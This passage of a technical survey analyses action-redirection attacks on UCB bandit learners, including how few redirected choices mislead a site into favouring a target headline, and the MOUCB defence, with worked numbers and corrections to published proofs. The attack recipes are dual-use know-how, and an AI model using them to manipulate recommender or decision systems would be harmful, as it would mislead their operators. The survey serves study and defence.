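|m_i − μ_i| ≤ (R_i / N_i) · D

Whether more data will correct the learner's estimate thus depends on the redirected share of the arm's own records. In the example with true means of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose that the adversary either stops after 100 redirected rounds or continues to redirect a tenth of all choices:

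| Choices of the arm | Mixture mean, 100 redirected in total | Mixture mean, a tenth redirected | 95% confidence radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8200 | 0.82 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.8920 | 0.82 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.8992 | 0.82 | 0.004 |

If the adversary stops, the offset shrinks like the error from a fixed corruption budget and is smaller than the radius after about 3,500 choices. If the adversary continues, the offset stays at −0.08, while the radius falls below 0.08 after about 290 choices.

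Whether the average converges to the true mean depends on whether R_i/N_i tends to zero, so R_i may grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than N_i. For the intervals to be valid, R_i must grow more slowly still. If it grows like √N_i, the offset and the radius shrink at the same rate, so the interval may never regain its stated reliability even though the average converges. If R_i grows faster, say like N_i^0.75, the offset still tends to zero but can eventually exceed the radius by any factor.

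The share may never settle. An adversary could leave the arm alone for a while, then redirect every choice for a much longer period, then leave it alone for longer still. The mixture mean would swing between the two true means, and the learner's average would follow it without converging. The theorem guarantees only that the gap between the learner's average and the mixture mean goes to zero.

The bias in arm i's average depends on the share of its N_i records that were redirected, not on the share of all T rounds. Redirecting 300 of the weaker headline's roughly 3,000 showings affects a tenth of its records but only 0.03% of the site's million visits. The attack on UCB relies on this difference.

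### Different truths, identical data

With a constant redirected share, the average converges to the wrong value. One might hope that a more sophisticated method could still extract the true means from the full record of choices and rewards. In general none can, as an example with three headlines shows. In each of the following worlds, the learner sees the same thing:

| | Click rate of arm 1 | Click rate of arm 2 | Click rate of arm 3 | Redirection |
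|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | a sixth of arm 1's choices to arm 3 |
| World B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | a sixth of arm 2's choices to arm 3 |
| World C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| In the learner's records | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | unknown |

Suppose that in World A the adversary rolls a die each time the learner chooses arm 1, and executes arm 3 instead if it comes up six. Each choice of arm 1 then yields a click with probability 5/6 · 0.6 = 0.5, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. In World B the adversary does the same to arm 2. So in all three worlds, the learner gets a click with probability 0.5 whenever it chooses arm 1 or arm 2, and never gets one when it chooses arm 3. Any sequence of choices and rewards therefore has the same probability in each world.

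No algorithm can therefore distinguish these worlds, however much data it collects. Any learner will behave the same way on average in A and B. It can't choose arm 1 and arm 2 in more than half of the rounds each, so in at least one of these two worlds it must choose the best arm at most half the time. Because world C is also indistinguishable from A and B, the learner can't tell whether there was an attack.

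The adversary needs the die because redirecting exactly every sixth choice of arm 1 would make every sixth reward 0, and a careful analyst would eventually notice the pattern. The adversary also has to keep attacking. With a fixed budget, it must stop at some point, after which arm 1's click rate in World A rises to 0.6 and the learner can start to tell the worlds apart.

Redirection is especially hard to detect when rewards are clicks, because a mixture of clicks from two headlines looks just like clicks from a third with an intermediate click rate. It can be easier to detect when rewards have more structure. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the adversary redirects some choices of an arm with mean 0.9 to an arm with mean 0.1. The redirected rewards would form a separate cluster eight standard deviations away, which a learner that knew the noise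 scale could easily detect. The clusters may not separate, however, if the arms' means are close together relative to the noise.

### What the data still determine

A learner can use the data to narrow down the true means if it knows an upper limit on the share of actions that are redirected. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) had already analyzed this kind of problem in econometrics. It considers a sample in which an unknown part of the observations is erroneous, and assumes that the error probability is at most a known λ. This limit often makes it possible to bound the quantity of interest, though no amount of data will determine its exact value. Without a limit, every observation might be an error, so the data would imply nothing about that quantity.

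They distinguish two models. Under contaminated sampling, whether an observation is erroneous has nothing to do with what its correct value would have been. Under corrupted sampling it may. If an event has a recorded frequency of Q, its true probability lies between

- (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) and Q/(1 − λ) under contaminated sampling,
- Q − λ and Q + λ under corrupted sampling,

with both ranges cut off at 0 and 1. Horowitz and Manski prove that these bounds are tight, so nothing narrower is possible without further information.

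Suppose a learner records 300 clicks in 600 choices of arm 1, and λ is 1/6, so up to 100 records may be false. This example ignores chance variation. In the contaminated case, only the genuine records matter. If all 100 false records are clicks, 200 clicks remain in 500 genuine records, a rate of 0.4. If none are, 300 clicks remain, a rate of 0.6. In the corrupted case, the values that the false records replaced matter too. If 100 false clicks replaced non-clicks, the true rate is 200 in 600, or 1/3. If 100 false non-clicks replaced clicks, it is 400 in 600, or 2/3.

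Redirection is a case of contaminated sampling. The adversary decides whether to redirect before the chosen arm produces a reward, so it can't single out the visitors who would have clicked. An adversary that edits rewards after seeing them can target those visitors, so the same share of false records leaves a wider range of possible true values.

In the published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), Manski and Horowitz object to the usual approach of robust statistics, which looks for a single estimate that errors in the data won't affect much. They prefer to report the bounds, because if the data can't determine the value, it is unclear what a single estimate would measure. In the bandit problem, a limit of A on the number of redirected rounds plays the role of λ, since it caps the redirected share of arm i's records at A/N_i. The confidence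 bounds that Liu and Lai built for their defence depend on this cap.

Two papers on contaminated bandits reach similar conclusions about finding the best arm. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) models each arm's rewards as a mixture of genuine and foreign ones, so the learner can know the mean of arm i only to within some constant U_i. To identify the best arm, it assumes that the best arm's mean minus its U exceeds every other arm's mean plus that arm's U. The three headlines violate this assumption because arm 1's lead of 0.1 in World A does not exceed the sum of the two arms' U values. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) warns against relying on contaminated means when rewards are unbounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, contaminating a share ε of them moves the mean by at most ε, but without such a limit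 the contaminated distribution may not have a finite mean. Redirection, however, moves the mean by at most ε · D even when rewards are unbounded, because the foreign rewards come from other arms of the same problem.

### How redirection compares with reward corruption

When actions are redirected, each mixture mean is a weighted average of the arms' true means, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Redirection therefore can't produce the impossible averages, such as negative click rates, that the attack by Jun and colleagues may need. If all arms are equally good, redirection has no effect on the averages beyond noise.

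This restriction can also narrow the range of possible truths. In the three-headline example, contaminated sampling allowed a click rate for arm 1 as low as 0.4, but only if the false records were all clicks. Redirection could produce such records only if some arm drew a click from every visitor. If the adversary redirects at most a sixth of each arm's choices, arm 2's true rate is at most 0.6 and arm 3's is 0, so no such arm exists here. The 100 redirected rounds can account for at most 60 of the 300 clicks. At least 240 must come from the other 500 rounds, so arm 1's true rate is at least 0.48.

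To lower an arm's average by a given amount, the adversary must redirect a share of the learner's choices of that arm equal to the amount divided by the gap between that arm's mean and the substitute's. Moving the average from 0.9 to 0.5 with a substitute of mean 0.1 requires redirecting half of those choices. With a substitute of mean 0.4 it requires four-fifths, and with one of mean 0.6 it is impossible. Liu and Lai accordingly describe redirection as harder than changing rewards directly. They report that the number of rounds attacked is of order log T. Jun and colleagues also report a figure of order log T, but theirs is the total size of the changes, so the two aren't directly comparable.

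Still, redirection can be treated as a form of reward corruption. Write the reward in round t as

r_t = μ_{I_t} + (μ_{I_t^0} − μ_{I_t}) + noise

The term in brackets is zero unless the adversary redirects the round, and its size is never more than D. So A redirected rounds shift the means by at most A · D in total. Combined with the martingale bound, this gives

|μ̂_i − μ_i| ≤ β(N_i) + A · D / N_i

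with probability at least 1 − δ, for all arms and at all times. It is the same kind of bound as for rewards corrupted with a known budget C, with C = A · D. The learner needs to know D or an upper limit on it, which it normally has to estimate from the same manipulated data.

The conversion concerns mean rewards, whereas the corruption budgets of the previous section count changes to actual rewards. Redirecting a single round can turn a missing click into a click, a change of 1, even if the two headlines' click rates differ by only 0.1. If we count changes to actual rewards, 300 redirected rounds could use up to 300 units of budget, and the added term for a headline with 3,000 showings would be 0.1. If we count changes in means, the same rounds use at most 30 units and the term is 0.01. The smaller figure is valid because the martingale bound already covers the chance differences between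 single rewards. When rewards are unbounded, only the count in means is useful, because a single substitution can change the actual reward by any amount.

In their journal version, Liu and Lai also suggest viewing the problem as a bandit whose means change a limited number of times. In most rounds, a choice of arm i has its usual mean, and in at most A rounds it has the mean of one of the K − 1 other arms. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, had already proved a concentration inequality for averages with changing means, including averages that give less weight to older rewards. Discounting old data makes sense when an arm's true mean has changed and the latest one is relevant. Under redirection, the true mean stays the same, and a learner that forgets old records lowers N_i, which makes it easier for the adversary to fill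 the remaining records with rewards from another arm.

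## 2020: how a few redirected choices mislead UCB

An adversary can corrupt a large share of an arm's records by redirecting a few choices, because UCB chooses an arm that looks poor only about log T times in T rounds.

Suppose a site has three headlines, A, B and C, with click rates of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, and an adversary wants it to favor B. Whenever the site chooses A, the adversary shows C instead. A's empirical mean settles near 0.02, which puts it 0.08 behind B. For a million visitors and σ = 1/2, the approximation from the background section gives

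N_A ≈ 9σ² log T / 0.08² ≈ 4,900

The site also chooses C about 4,900 times, and the adversary can leave those choices unchanged. The adversary therefore redirects about half a percent of all rounds, while the site chooses B in 99% of them. The site loses about 100,000 clicks, half of what A would have brought.

The false average makes the site choose A only rarely, so the adversary needs only a few redirections to change every one of those choices. No genuine records come in to reduce the offset, so the redirected share R_A/N_A stays close to 1.

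A site that shows all three headlines equally often chooses A about 333,000 times, so the same 4,900 redirected rounds lower A's average by less than 0.003. The adversary would have to redirect more than five-ninths of A's choices, or about 185,000 rounds, to push A behind B. But equal sampling loses about 93,000 clicks even if nobody attacks, almost as many as UCB loses under attack.

The adversary gains nothing by leaving some choices of A unchanged. If it redirected only 80% of them, A's average would be 0.056 and the site would choose A about 16,000 times. The adversary would then have to redirect 12,800 choices instead of 4,900.

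The adversary also has to keep redirecting choices. If it stops after a million visitors, the site tries A again within roughly 3,000 more. This adds a genuine record, which on average raises A's mean by more than it shrinks A's bonus. A's total therefore tends to rise, the site chooses A more often, and A's average overtakes B's after about 3,900 genuine records. An attacker who rewrites rewards can avoid this by pushing an average far down early on, as in the simulation by Jun and colleagues. Redirection can't push A's average below 0.02, except by chance, so the adversary must redirect the choice each time the site returns to A.

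Bad luck can set off the same feedback without an adversary. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms tuned for the lowest possible expected regret. They find that very large regret is much more common than one would expect from the average, and that it most likely arises when the best arm happens to give below-average rewards the first few times it is tried. The algorithm then underestimates that arm and stops collecting the data that would correct the estimate.

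### Searching for the worst arm

In the example, the adversary knew that C was the worst headline. An adversary that knows the worst arm can simply redirect every choice of a non-target arm to it. As in a reward attack with known means, the target then appears to be the best arm, and a good learner rarely chooses any other. Liu and Lai call this the oracle attack and regard it as impractical, because a real attacker wouldn't know the true means.

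Their own attack estimates them along the way from the attacker's averages μ̂⁰_j, which are sorted by executed arm. The attacker leaves the first K rounds alone, in which UCB tries every arm once. From then on, it lets each choice of the target through and redirects every other choice to the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound,

μ̂⁰_j − β(N⁰_j)

where N⁰_j is the number of times arm j has been executed and β is the ordinary confidence radius. This is the UCB rule turned upside down, so the attacker also tries arms that it has seen too rarely to rule out as the worst.

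How often does the attacker pick the wrong substitute? Write μ_w for the lowest true mean and g_j = μ_j − μ_w for arm j's lead over the worst arm. As long as the attacker's confidence intervals hold, arm j's lower bound is above μ_j − 2β(N⁰_j), and the worst arm's is below μ_w. Arm j can therefore have the smallest lower bound only while 2β(N⁰_j) exceeds g_j, which limits the number of such mistakes to about

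(8σ² / g_j²) · log(π²KT² / (3δ))

Each mistake gives the learner a reward whose mean is too high by g_j. Added up over all arms but the worst, the excess is at most

S = Σ_j (8σ² / g_j) · log(π²KT² / (3δ))

Lemma 4 of the journal version turns this into an upper bound on what the learner sees. For every non-target arm i,

μ̂_i ≤ μ_w + S/N_i + noise

The noise term is the wide radius around the mixture mean from Lemma 3. This term and S/N_i both shrink as N_i grows, so the learner's average for arm i falls towards the lowest true mean, regardless of arm i's own true mean. The target's average stays correct because the attacker never changes the learner's action when it chooses the target.

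### What the attack costs

Theorem 1 limits the number of redirected rounds. UCB chooses a non-target arm i only if its average plus its bonus is at least as large as the target's total. The target's total is at least its true mean, because its bonus outweighs any error in its average (with ten arms and δ = 0.05, this holds from round 14 on). Write g for the target's lead over the worst arm. Whenever UCB chooses arm i, we then have

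g ≤ S/N_i + noise + 3σ √(log T / N_i)

All three terms on the right shrink as N_i grows, so at some point the inequality fails and the learner stops choosing arm i. Solving for N_i and multiplying by the K − 1 non-target arms gives the theorem's limit, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Corollary 1 states its order of magnitude. Leaving out one term that the others dominate, it is

O( (Kσ² log T / g²) · (K + Σ_j g/g_j) )

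The number of redirected choices rises with the square of σ/g, so the attacker must redirect many choices to promote a target that is barely better than the worst arm. The sum over g/g_j comes from the attacker's mistakes, and it is large when other arms are nearly as bad as the worst one.

We can improve this bound by a factor of K. The proof uses the radius with K outside the logarithm, although the ordinary β is valid around the mixture mean. It also counts the full excess S for each of the K − 1 non-target arms, but the attacker's mistakes total S across all these arms. If we use β and count S only once, the same algebra gives O((σ² log T / g²) · (K + Σ_j g/g_j)).

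Liu and Lai tested the attack on ten arms with normally distributed rewards and a noise scale of 0.1, averaging the results over 20 trials of ten million rounds each. The best arm had a mean of 1.0, the target 0.2 and the worst arm 0.1. Without an attack, UCB should choose this target only two or three times. They report that under attack it chose the target very frequently. By Theorem 1, with δ = 0.05, the attacker redirects at most about 27,200 rounds, or 0.27% of the total. The improved version lowers this limit to about 5,500. Both limits are for the worst case, but the approximation for UCB's counts predicts about 145 choices for each of the nine non-target arms, or roughly 1,300 in all.

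Liu and Lai then raised the noise scale to 0.3 and 0.5, and the number of redirected rounds rose, as predicted. For 0.5, the approximation gives 29,000 to 33,000 redirected rounds, depending on whether one counts rounds in which the learner chose the worst arm itself, which need no swap. They show their results only as curves, on a chart whose vertical axis ends at about 30,000, which is consistent with this estimate.

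Another experiment used target leads g of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with the noise scale equal to g. The attack cost due to UCB's own exploration should then be about the same in each case, so the differences should come mainly from mistakes about which arm is worst. With the same ten means, the sum of g/g_j is about 5.7, 17 and 25. The attack cost rose with this sum, on a chart whose axis ends at 1,500.

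Liu and Lai also ran UCB for ten million rounds against an attacker who could redirect at most 2,000 of them. The target arm had a mean reward of 0.6, and the best arm had a mean of 1.0. UCB's regret still grew linearly. The attack extends to a set of acceptable target arms, provided that the worst arm isn't among them.

### Why it takes about log T swaps

No redirection attack can mislead UCB with far fewer redirected choices. Apart from noise, the other arms' averages can't fall below μ_w, so they are never more than g below the target's. UCB therefore chooses each of these arms at least about 9σ² log T / g² times. If an arm is better than the target, the attacker must redirect a fixed share of those choices to keep the genuine records from raising that arm's average above the target's.

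Attackers who can alter rewards by any amount don't face this limit. The attack mentioned earlier, with a total change of order √log T, relies on pushing averages far below anything the arms could produce. Even so, it can't be improved much. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) shows that, with two arms, an attacker who wants UCB to choose the better arm in only a small fraction of the rounds must make a total change of at least order Δ + σ√log T, where Δ is the gap between the arms.

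When rewards lie between 0 and 1, altering them takes at least as much interference, in order of magnitude, as redirecting choices. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider UCB with the bonus √(8 log t / N_i), where N_i is the number of times arm i has been chosen. They prove that, once t is large enough, UCB has chosen every arm at least log(t/2) times, whatever rewards it received. Late in the run, an arm with fewer choices has an average reward plus bonus above 2.8, even if all its rewards were 0. Any other arm's sum drops below 2 after a little more than 8 log t choices, because its average can't exceed 1, so UCB must eventually choose the neglected arm.

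An attacker therefore can't cause regret proportional to T if its total change grows more slowly than log T (formally, at most (log T)^(1−ε) for some positive ε). That change is too small to outweigh even the minimum number of records for the best arm. The same argument applies to redirection, because swapping one arm for another changes such a reward by at most 1.

Rangi and colleagues also give an attack that matches this limit up to a constant factor. It replaces every reward from a non-target arm with 0 and has to alter about K log T / μ_target² rewards in expectation. Unlike the attack by Jun and colleagues, this attack always works when the rewards are clicks. The reward of 0 serves the same purpose as the worst arm in redirection, so the target's lead over 0, μ_target, replaces g.

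### When the target is the worst arm

If the target is the worst arm, g is zero and the attack fails. Every mixture mean is at least μ_w, so no substitution can make another arm look worse than the target. If the attacker redirects all other choices to the target, all arms look equally good. UCB then divides its choices about evenly, and the attacker has to redirect about (K − 1)/K of them.

Liu and Lai state in Theorem 2 that an attack that redirects on the order of log T rounds can't make UCB choose the worst arm more than T − O(T^α) times. They seem to mean that UCB chooses the other arms at least on the order of T^α times, although O strictly gives only an upper limit. The condition on α is α < 9/(64K) in the conference paper and the preprint of the longer article, α ≤ 1 in the journal version, and α < 1 in Liu's (2024) dissertation, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Sequential Decision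 Making Algorithms*.

With ten arms, the early version establishes almost nothing, because T^(9/640) is only about 1.25 for ten million rounds and overtakes log T only beyond roughly 10^187 rounds. The journal proof aims to show that the number of other choices is proportional to T, which would be a real obstacle for the attacker.

We can prove a stronger result directly by setting the budget A to a fixed multiple of log T and considering the last round in which the learner chooses the target.

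- Suppose the learner has by then chosen the best arm more than 2A times. More than half of those records are genuine, so the best arm's mixture mean is at least halfway up from the lowest to the highest true mean. The target's total can match this only while the target has few records, on the order of log T.
- Suppose instead that the learner has chosen the best arm at most 2A times. The best arm then still has a large bonus, and the target needs redirected records of its own to keep up. A budget of A allows at most on the order of (log T)^(3/2) choices of the target before they become too diluted.

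If the attacker's budget is logarithmic, then with high probability the worst arm gets a vanishing share of the rounds, even if the attacker knows all the true means.

A larger budget changes the picture. In Proposition 1 of the journal version, Liu and Lai consider an attacker who knows the means and works from both sides. It redirects all other choices to the worst arm, and it also redirects some choices of the target to the best arm, which raises the target's average. Let a be the lead that the target gains in this way and D the gap between the highest and the lowest true mean. Since the learner chooses the target in nearly all T rounds, the attacker must redirect a share a/D of them. The total cost is roughly

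aT/D + 9(K − 1)σ² log T / a²

A bigger lead makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The best compromise is a lead proportional to (log T / T)^(1/3), which gives a total of order T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3). The journal text gives the best number of redirected target choices as T^(2/3) (log T)^(2/3), but the logarithm's exponent appears to be a misprint for 1/3, because the formula in the same text contains the cube root of T² log(T/K).

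Liu and Lai conclude that no effective attack exists for the worst arm. This is true if an effective attack may redirect only a logarithmic number of rounds, or if it must secure all but about log T of the choices, which would require redirecting a number of rounds proportional to T. An attacker who relaxes both requirements can still succeed. With the ten means from the simulation, σ = 0.1 and the worst arm as the target, the formula above gives about 220,000 redirected rounds out of ten million. That is some 170 times as many as for the second-worst arm, but only about 2% of all rounds, and UCB would choose the worst arm more than 99% of the time.

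## 2020: confidence bounds that allow for the largest possible offset

UCB fails under redirection because it relies on its interval for an arm even when nearly all of that arm's records come from another arm. In the journal version of their paper, Liu and Lai propose widening the interval to cover the largest distortion the adversary could have caused. This requires an upper limit A on the number of redirected rounds, but not the actual number. A may grow with T.

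Liu and Lai write that the existing defences do not apply to redirection. This is true of those that rely on random sampling, but the wider radius for a known corruption budget C still works if A · D replaces C. Here D is the gap between the highest and the lowest true mean, which the learner does not know.

### The largest possible offset

With this wider radius, the upper confidence bound on arm i's true mean is the empirical mean plus a noise radius ρ plus an offset term, which covers the case in which the adversary spends all A redirections on that arm:

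μ_i ≤ μ̂_i + ρ(N_i) + (A/N_i) · D

For the noise radius, Liu and Lai use the wide one from their Lemma 3,

ρ(N) = √((2σ²K/N) · log(π²N² / (3δ)))

although the narrower martingale radius β(N) would do just as well.

With A = 3,000 and D = 0.9, the offset term is 0.45 for an arm with 6,000 records and 0.0045 for one with 600,000. If the learner has chosen an arm fewer than A times, its offset term is larger than D, which is reasonable because all its records might be false.

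The learner can't reliably estimate D from the difference between its highest and lowest averages, because both come from manipulated records. The attack on UCB lowers the average of every non-target arm towards the worst arm's mean, so the observed difference is little more than the target's lead over the worst arm. In Liu and Lai's basic simulation of the attack, that lead was 0.1, while D was 0.9. A learner that used 0.1 as D would make its offset term nine times too small and would still fail to find the best arm.

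### At least half the gap stays visible

Liu and Lai's solution is to choose every arm 2A times before comparing any averages. Let R_b and R_w be the numbers of redirected rounds among the choices of the best and the worst arm. The adversary pays for both from the same budget, so R_b + R_w ≤ A. Redirection can lower the best arm's mixture mean and raise the worst arm's, but only this far:

m_b ≥ μ_b − (R_b/N_b) · D

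m_w ≤ μ_w + (R_w/N_w) · D

Since N_b and N_w are both at least 2A, subtracting gives

m_b − m_w ≥ D − ((R_b + R_w)/(2A)) · D ≥ D/2

Suppose the best arm has a mean of 1.0, the worst 0.1, and the learner has chosen each 6,000 times. If the adversary uses all 3,000 redirections on the best arm, that arm's mixture mean is 0.55, which is 0.45 above the worst arm's. If it uses 1,500 on each, the mixture means are 0.775 and 0.325, and the difference is again 0.45. The arms remain distinguishable because they share one budget, whereas an adversary with 3,000 redirections for each arm could make them look identical.

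The learner sees averages instead of mixture means, and it doesn't know which arms are the best and the worst. It therefore adds the noise radii and takes the largest value over all pairs of arms:

D̂ = 2 · max over i, j of {μ̂_i − μ̂_j + ρ(N_i) + ρ(N_j)}

D̂ is twice the distance between the lowest lower end and the highest upper end of all the arms' noise intervals. The pairs compared include the best and worst arms, for which the expression in braces is at least m_b − m_w, so D̂ ≥ D.

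An estimate that is merely large enough would be useless if it could be arbitrarily large. Liu and Lai's Lemma 5 limits it on both sides:

D ≤ D̂ ≤ 2D + 8ρ(2A)

The upper limit holds because redirection can't push a mixture mean outside the range of the true means, so two mixture means differ by at most D. Each arm's average adds an error of at most one radius, and the formula for D̂ adds another radius per arm, which makes four for the two arms. None exceeds ρ(2A), because every arm has at least 2A records and ρ shrinks as records accumulate (for δ ≤ 1/3, which the lemma assumes). Doubling the sum gives 2D + 8ρ(2A). The adversary can thus make D̂ too large, by at most a factor of two plus noise, but never too small.

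The learner can open by choosing every arm cA times instead of 2A, for any c > 1. At c = 1 the adversary can hide the whole gap, but for larger c at least a share 1 − 1/c of it stays visible, and the multiplier in D̂ becomes c/(c − 1) instead of 2. With c = 3, the multiplier falls to 1.5, but the opening takes 1.5 times as long.

### The MOUCB rule

Liu and Lai call the resulting learner MOUCB, for maximum offset upper confidence bound. It works as follows:

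1. For the first 2AK rounds, choose whichever arm has the fewest choices so far. Each arm ends up with 2A records.
2. In every later round, compute D̂ from the current averages and counts of all arms.
3. Compute an index for every arm i, the sum of its average, its noise radius and its offset term: μ̂_i + ρ(N_i) + (A/N_i) · D̂.
4. Choose the arm with the largest index, and record the reward under that arm.

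D̂ is the same for all arms, so the offset term favors arms with few records. The ordinary UCB bonus favors them too. The offset term shrinks faster, in inverse proportion to the number of records rather than to its square root, but it stays larger than the UCB bonus until an arm has very many records.

Unlike UCB's total, MOUCB's index doesn't contain the round number, so while the learner ignores an arm, the arm's index changes only through D̂.

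### One index by hand

Liu and Lai tested MOUCB on ten arms with true means of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, with A = 3,000 and δ = 0.05. They don't restate the noise scale for this experiment, so the calculations below assume 0.1, the value in their basic attack simulation.

Suppose that during the opening the adversary redirects 2,000 of the 6,000 choices of the best arm to the worst arm and leaves everything else alone. Ignoring chance variation in the averages, the best arm's index has these parts:

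- The average is (4,000 · 1.0 + 2,000 · 0.1) / 6,000 = 0.700.
- The noise radius is ρ(6,000) = √((2 · 0.01 · 10 / 6,000) · 21.6) ≈ 0.027.
- The highest average is now 0.9, from the second-best arm, and the lowest is 0.1. With two radii the difference comes to 0.854, so D̂ ≈ 1.71. The true gap is 0.9.
- The offset term is (3,000/6,000) · 1.71 ≈ 0.854.

The index is 0.700 + 0.027 + 0.854 = 1.581, well above the arm's true mean of 1.0. The second-best arm nevertheless comes out ahead, since all arms have equally many records at this point and the higher average decides:

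| Arm | Records | Average | Noise radius | Offset term | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, right after the opening | 6,000 | 0.700 | 0.027 | 0.854 | 1.581 |
| Second-best, right after the opening | 6,000 | 0.900 | 0.027 | 0.854 | 1.781 |
| Second-best, 1,820 choices later | 7,820 | 0.900 | 0.024 | 0.653 | 1.576 |
| Best, at that time | 6,000 | 0.700 | 0.027 | 0.851 | 1.577 |

So the learner first chooses the second-best arm (and for some rounds the third-best), and each choice of an arm shrinks that arm's offset term. After about 1,800 more choices of the second-best arm, the best arm has the largest index again. Each new choice of the best arm adds a genuine record, so its average rises towards 1.0 while its offset term falls. Its index never drops below 1.0, because the redirected rounds lower the average by 2,000 · 0.9 / N and the offset term adds at least 3,000 · 0.9 / N. No other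 arm's index can stay above 1.0 for long, so the learner eventually settles on the best arm.

### Why the regret is of order max(log T, A)

The proof follows the one for UCB in the background section. Assume that every average lies within ρ of its mixture mean at all times, which has a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose that after the opening the learner chooses some arm a other than the best. Arm a's index is then at least as large as the best arm's, which in turn is at least μ_b:

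μ_b ≤ μ̂_a + ρ(N_a) + (A/N_a) · D̂

The right-hand side can't be much larger than μ_a once N_a is large. The average μ̂_a exceeds arm a's mixture mean by at most ρ(N_a). The mixture mean exceeds μ_a by at most (A/N_a) · Δ_a, because no substitute is more than Δ_a better than arm a. And D̂ is at most 2D + 8ρ(2A) by Lemma 5. Putting this together gives

Δ_a ≤ 2ρ(N_a) + (A/N_a) · (Δ_a + 2D + 8ρ(2A))

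Both terms on the right shrink as the learner collects records for arm a, and the learner stops choosing that arm when their sum falls below Δ_a. This takes on the order of log T / Δ_a² choices for the noise term and A · D / Δ_a for the offset term. Each choice of arm a adds Δ_a to the regret, so with K, σ and the gaps fixed, the regret is of order max(log T, A). If the adversary can redirect only about log T rounds, MOUCB keeps its regret at order log T, while UCB's is proportional to T. This analysis does not settle whether another learner could avoid a loss of order A.

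In this bound, the number of arms K multiplies the logarithm because the radius ρ is wide. The proof uses only the facts that ρ is a valid radius around the mixture mean and that it shrinks as N grows. Replacing ρ with β moves K inside the logarithm, both in the noise term and in ρ(2A).

The theorem's log T comes from replacing N_a by T inside the logarithm of ρ. If we keep N_a, the inequality fails beyond some number of choices that doesn't depend on T. So as long as the radii hold, MOUCB chooses poor arms only a limited number of times, even in an endless run. This is consistent with Lai and Robbins's lower bound of order log T, which concerns expected regret. With δ fixed at 0.05, the radii may fail in up to one run in twenty, and the learner may then lose an amount proportional to T. To limit the expected regret, the learner can set δ to 1/T, but the bound then grows with log T again.

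Liu and Lai define regret as an expectation but state that their theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem is therefore most naturally read as bounding the sum of the gaps over the arms actually chosen.

### The constants in Theorem 3

The last step of the proof turns the inequality into a limit on N_a. Write it as

Δ ≤ x/√N + y/N

with x² = 8σ²K · log(π²T²/(3δ)) and y = A · (Δ_a + 2D + 8ρ(2A)). At least one of the two terms must be Δ/2 or more, since otherwise their sum would be less than Δ. If it is the noise term, then N ≤ 4x²/Δ². If it is the offset term, then N ≤ 2y/Δ. Therefore

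N ≤ max(4x²/Δ², 2y/Δ)

Both the preprint and the journal version print max(x²/Δ², y/Δ) instead, without the factors of 4 and 2, which doesn't follow from the inequality. With x = y = Δ = 1, N would be at most 1, but N = 2 also satisfies the inequality, because 1/√2 + 1/2 is about 1.21.

The corrected bound on the regret is

Σ_{a≠b} max{ (32σ²K/Δ_a) · log(π²T²/(3δ)), 2A · (Δ_a + 2D + 8ρ(2A)) }

The corrected bound has the same order as the printed one. Solving the quadratic exactly shows that N is at most 2.62 times the printed limit, where 2.62 is the square of the golden ratio. For the ten arms in the experiment, the printed bound on the regret is about 68,000 and the corrected one is about 136,000. A sharper argument might still justify the smaller figure, because other steps in the proof are somewhat loose.

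A second omission is easier to fix. Liu and Lai define regret by the rewards the learner receives, which depend on the executed arms, but their proof adds up the gaps of the chosen arms. The two totals can differ only in redirected rounds, by at most D per round, so regret counted by executed arms is larger by at most A · D. In the experiment, the adversary could redirect at most 2,000 rounds, so this adds at most 2,000 · 0.9 = 1,800.

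### The experiment

Liu and Lai tested MOUCB in the setting where UCB's regret had grown linearly, in which the adversary made at most 2,000 redirections and the target arm had a mean of 0.6. They ran MOUCB and UCB for ten million rounds under three conditions (the attack from the previous section, the oracle attack and no attack) and averaged the results over 20 trials. Both attacks misled UCB, but MOUCB's curves were almost identical in all three conditions. Liu and Lai conclude that even under the oracle attack, MOUCB performs almost as well as UCB does without an attack.

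The experiment confirms that UCB breaks down, but it is a weak test of MOUCB. Both attacks redirect nearly every choice of a non-target arm from the beginning. This needs few redirections against UCB, which soon stops choosing those arms; by the approximation for UCB's counts, about 50 should be enough here. But MOUCB begins by cycling through all ten arms, and the oracle attack has to redirect eight choices in every cycle. If it stops when its 2,000 redirections run out, it ends after 2,500 of the 60,000 opening rounds, having falsified only 250 records per arm.

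At the end of the opening, those 250 records are about 4% of each arm's total. The best arm's average is about 0.96 and the second-best arm's is 0.87, so the attack hasn't changed their order. An ordinary UCB learner that first chose every arm 6,000 times would have withstood the attack too. The experiment therefore shows little about the offset term, the algorithm's distinctive part. A harder test would let the adversary concentrate its 2,000 redirections on the best arm, as in the worked example. The best arm's average would then be only 0.7 at the end of the opening, and the learner would need the offset term to guarantee recovery.

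### The price of caution

MOUCB's protection adds regret even when no one attacks. With A = 3,000 and ten arms, the opening lasts 2 · 3,000 · 10 = 60,000 rounds, in which the learner chooses each arm 6,000 times. The gaps of the nine poorer arms are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, which add up to 4.5, so the opening alone produces a regret of 6,000 · 4.5 = 27,000.

By the approximation from the background section, ordinary UCB's total regret over ten million rounds is only about 41. Lehéricy's *GTRL bandits* derives a guaranteed limit on the choices made by a family of UCB rules, and even that limit allows ordinary UCB a regret of only about 164.

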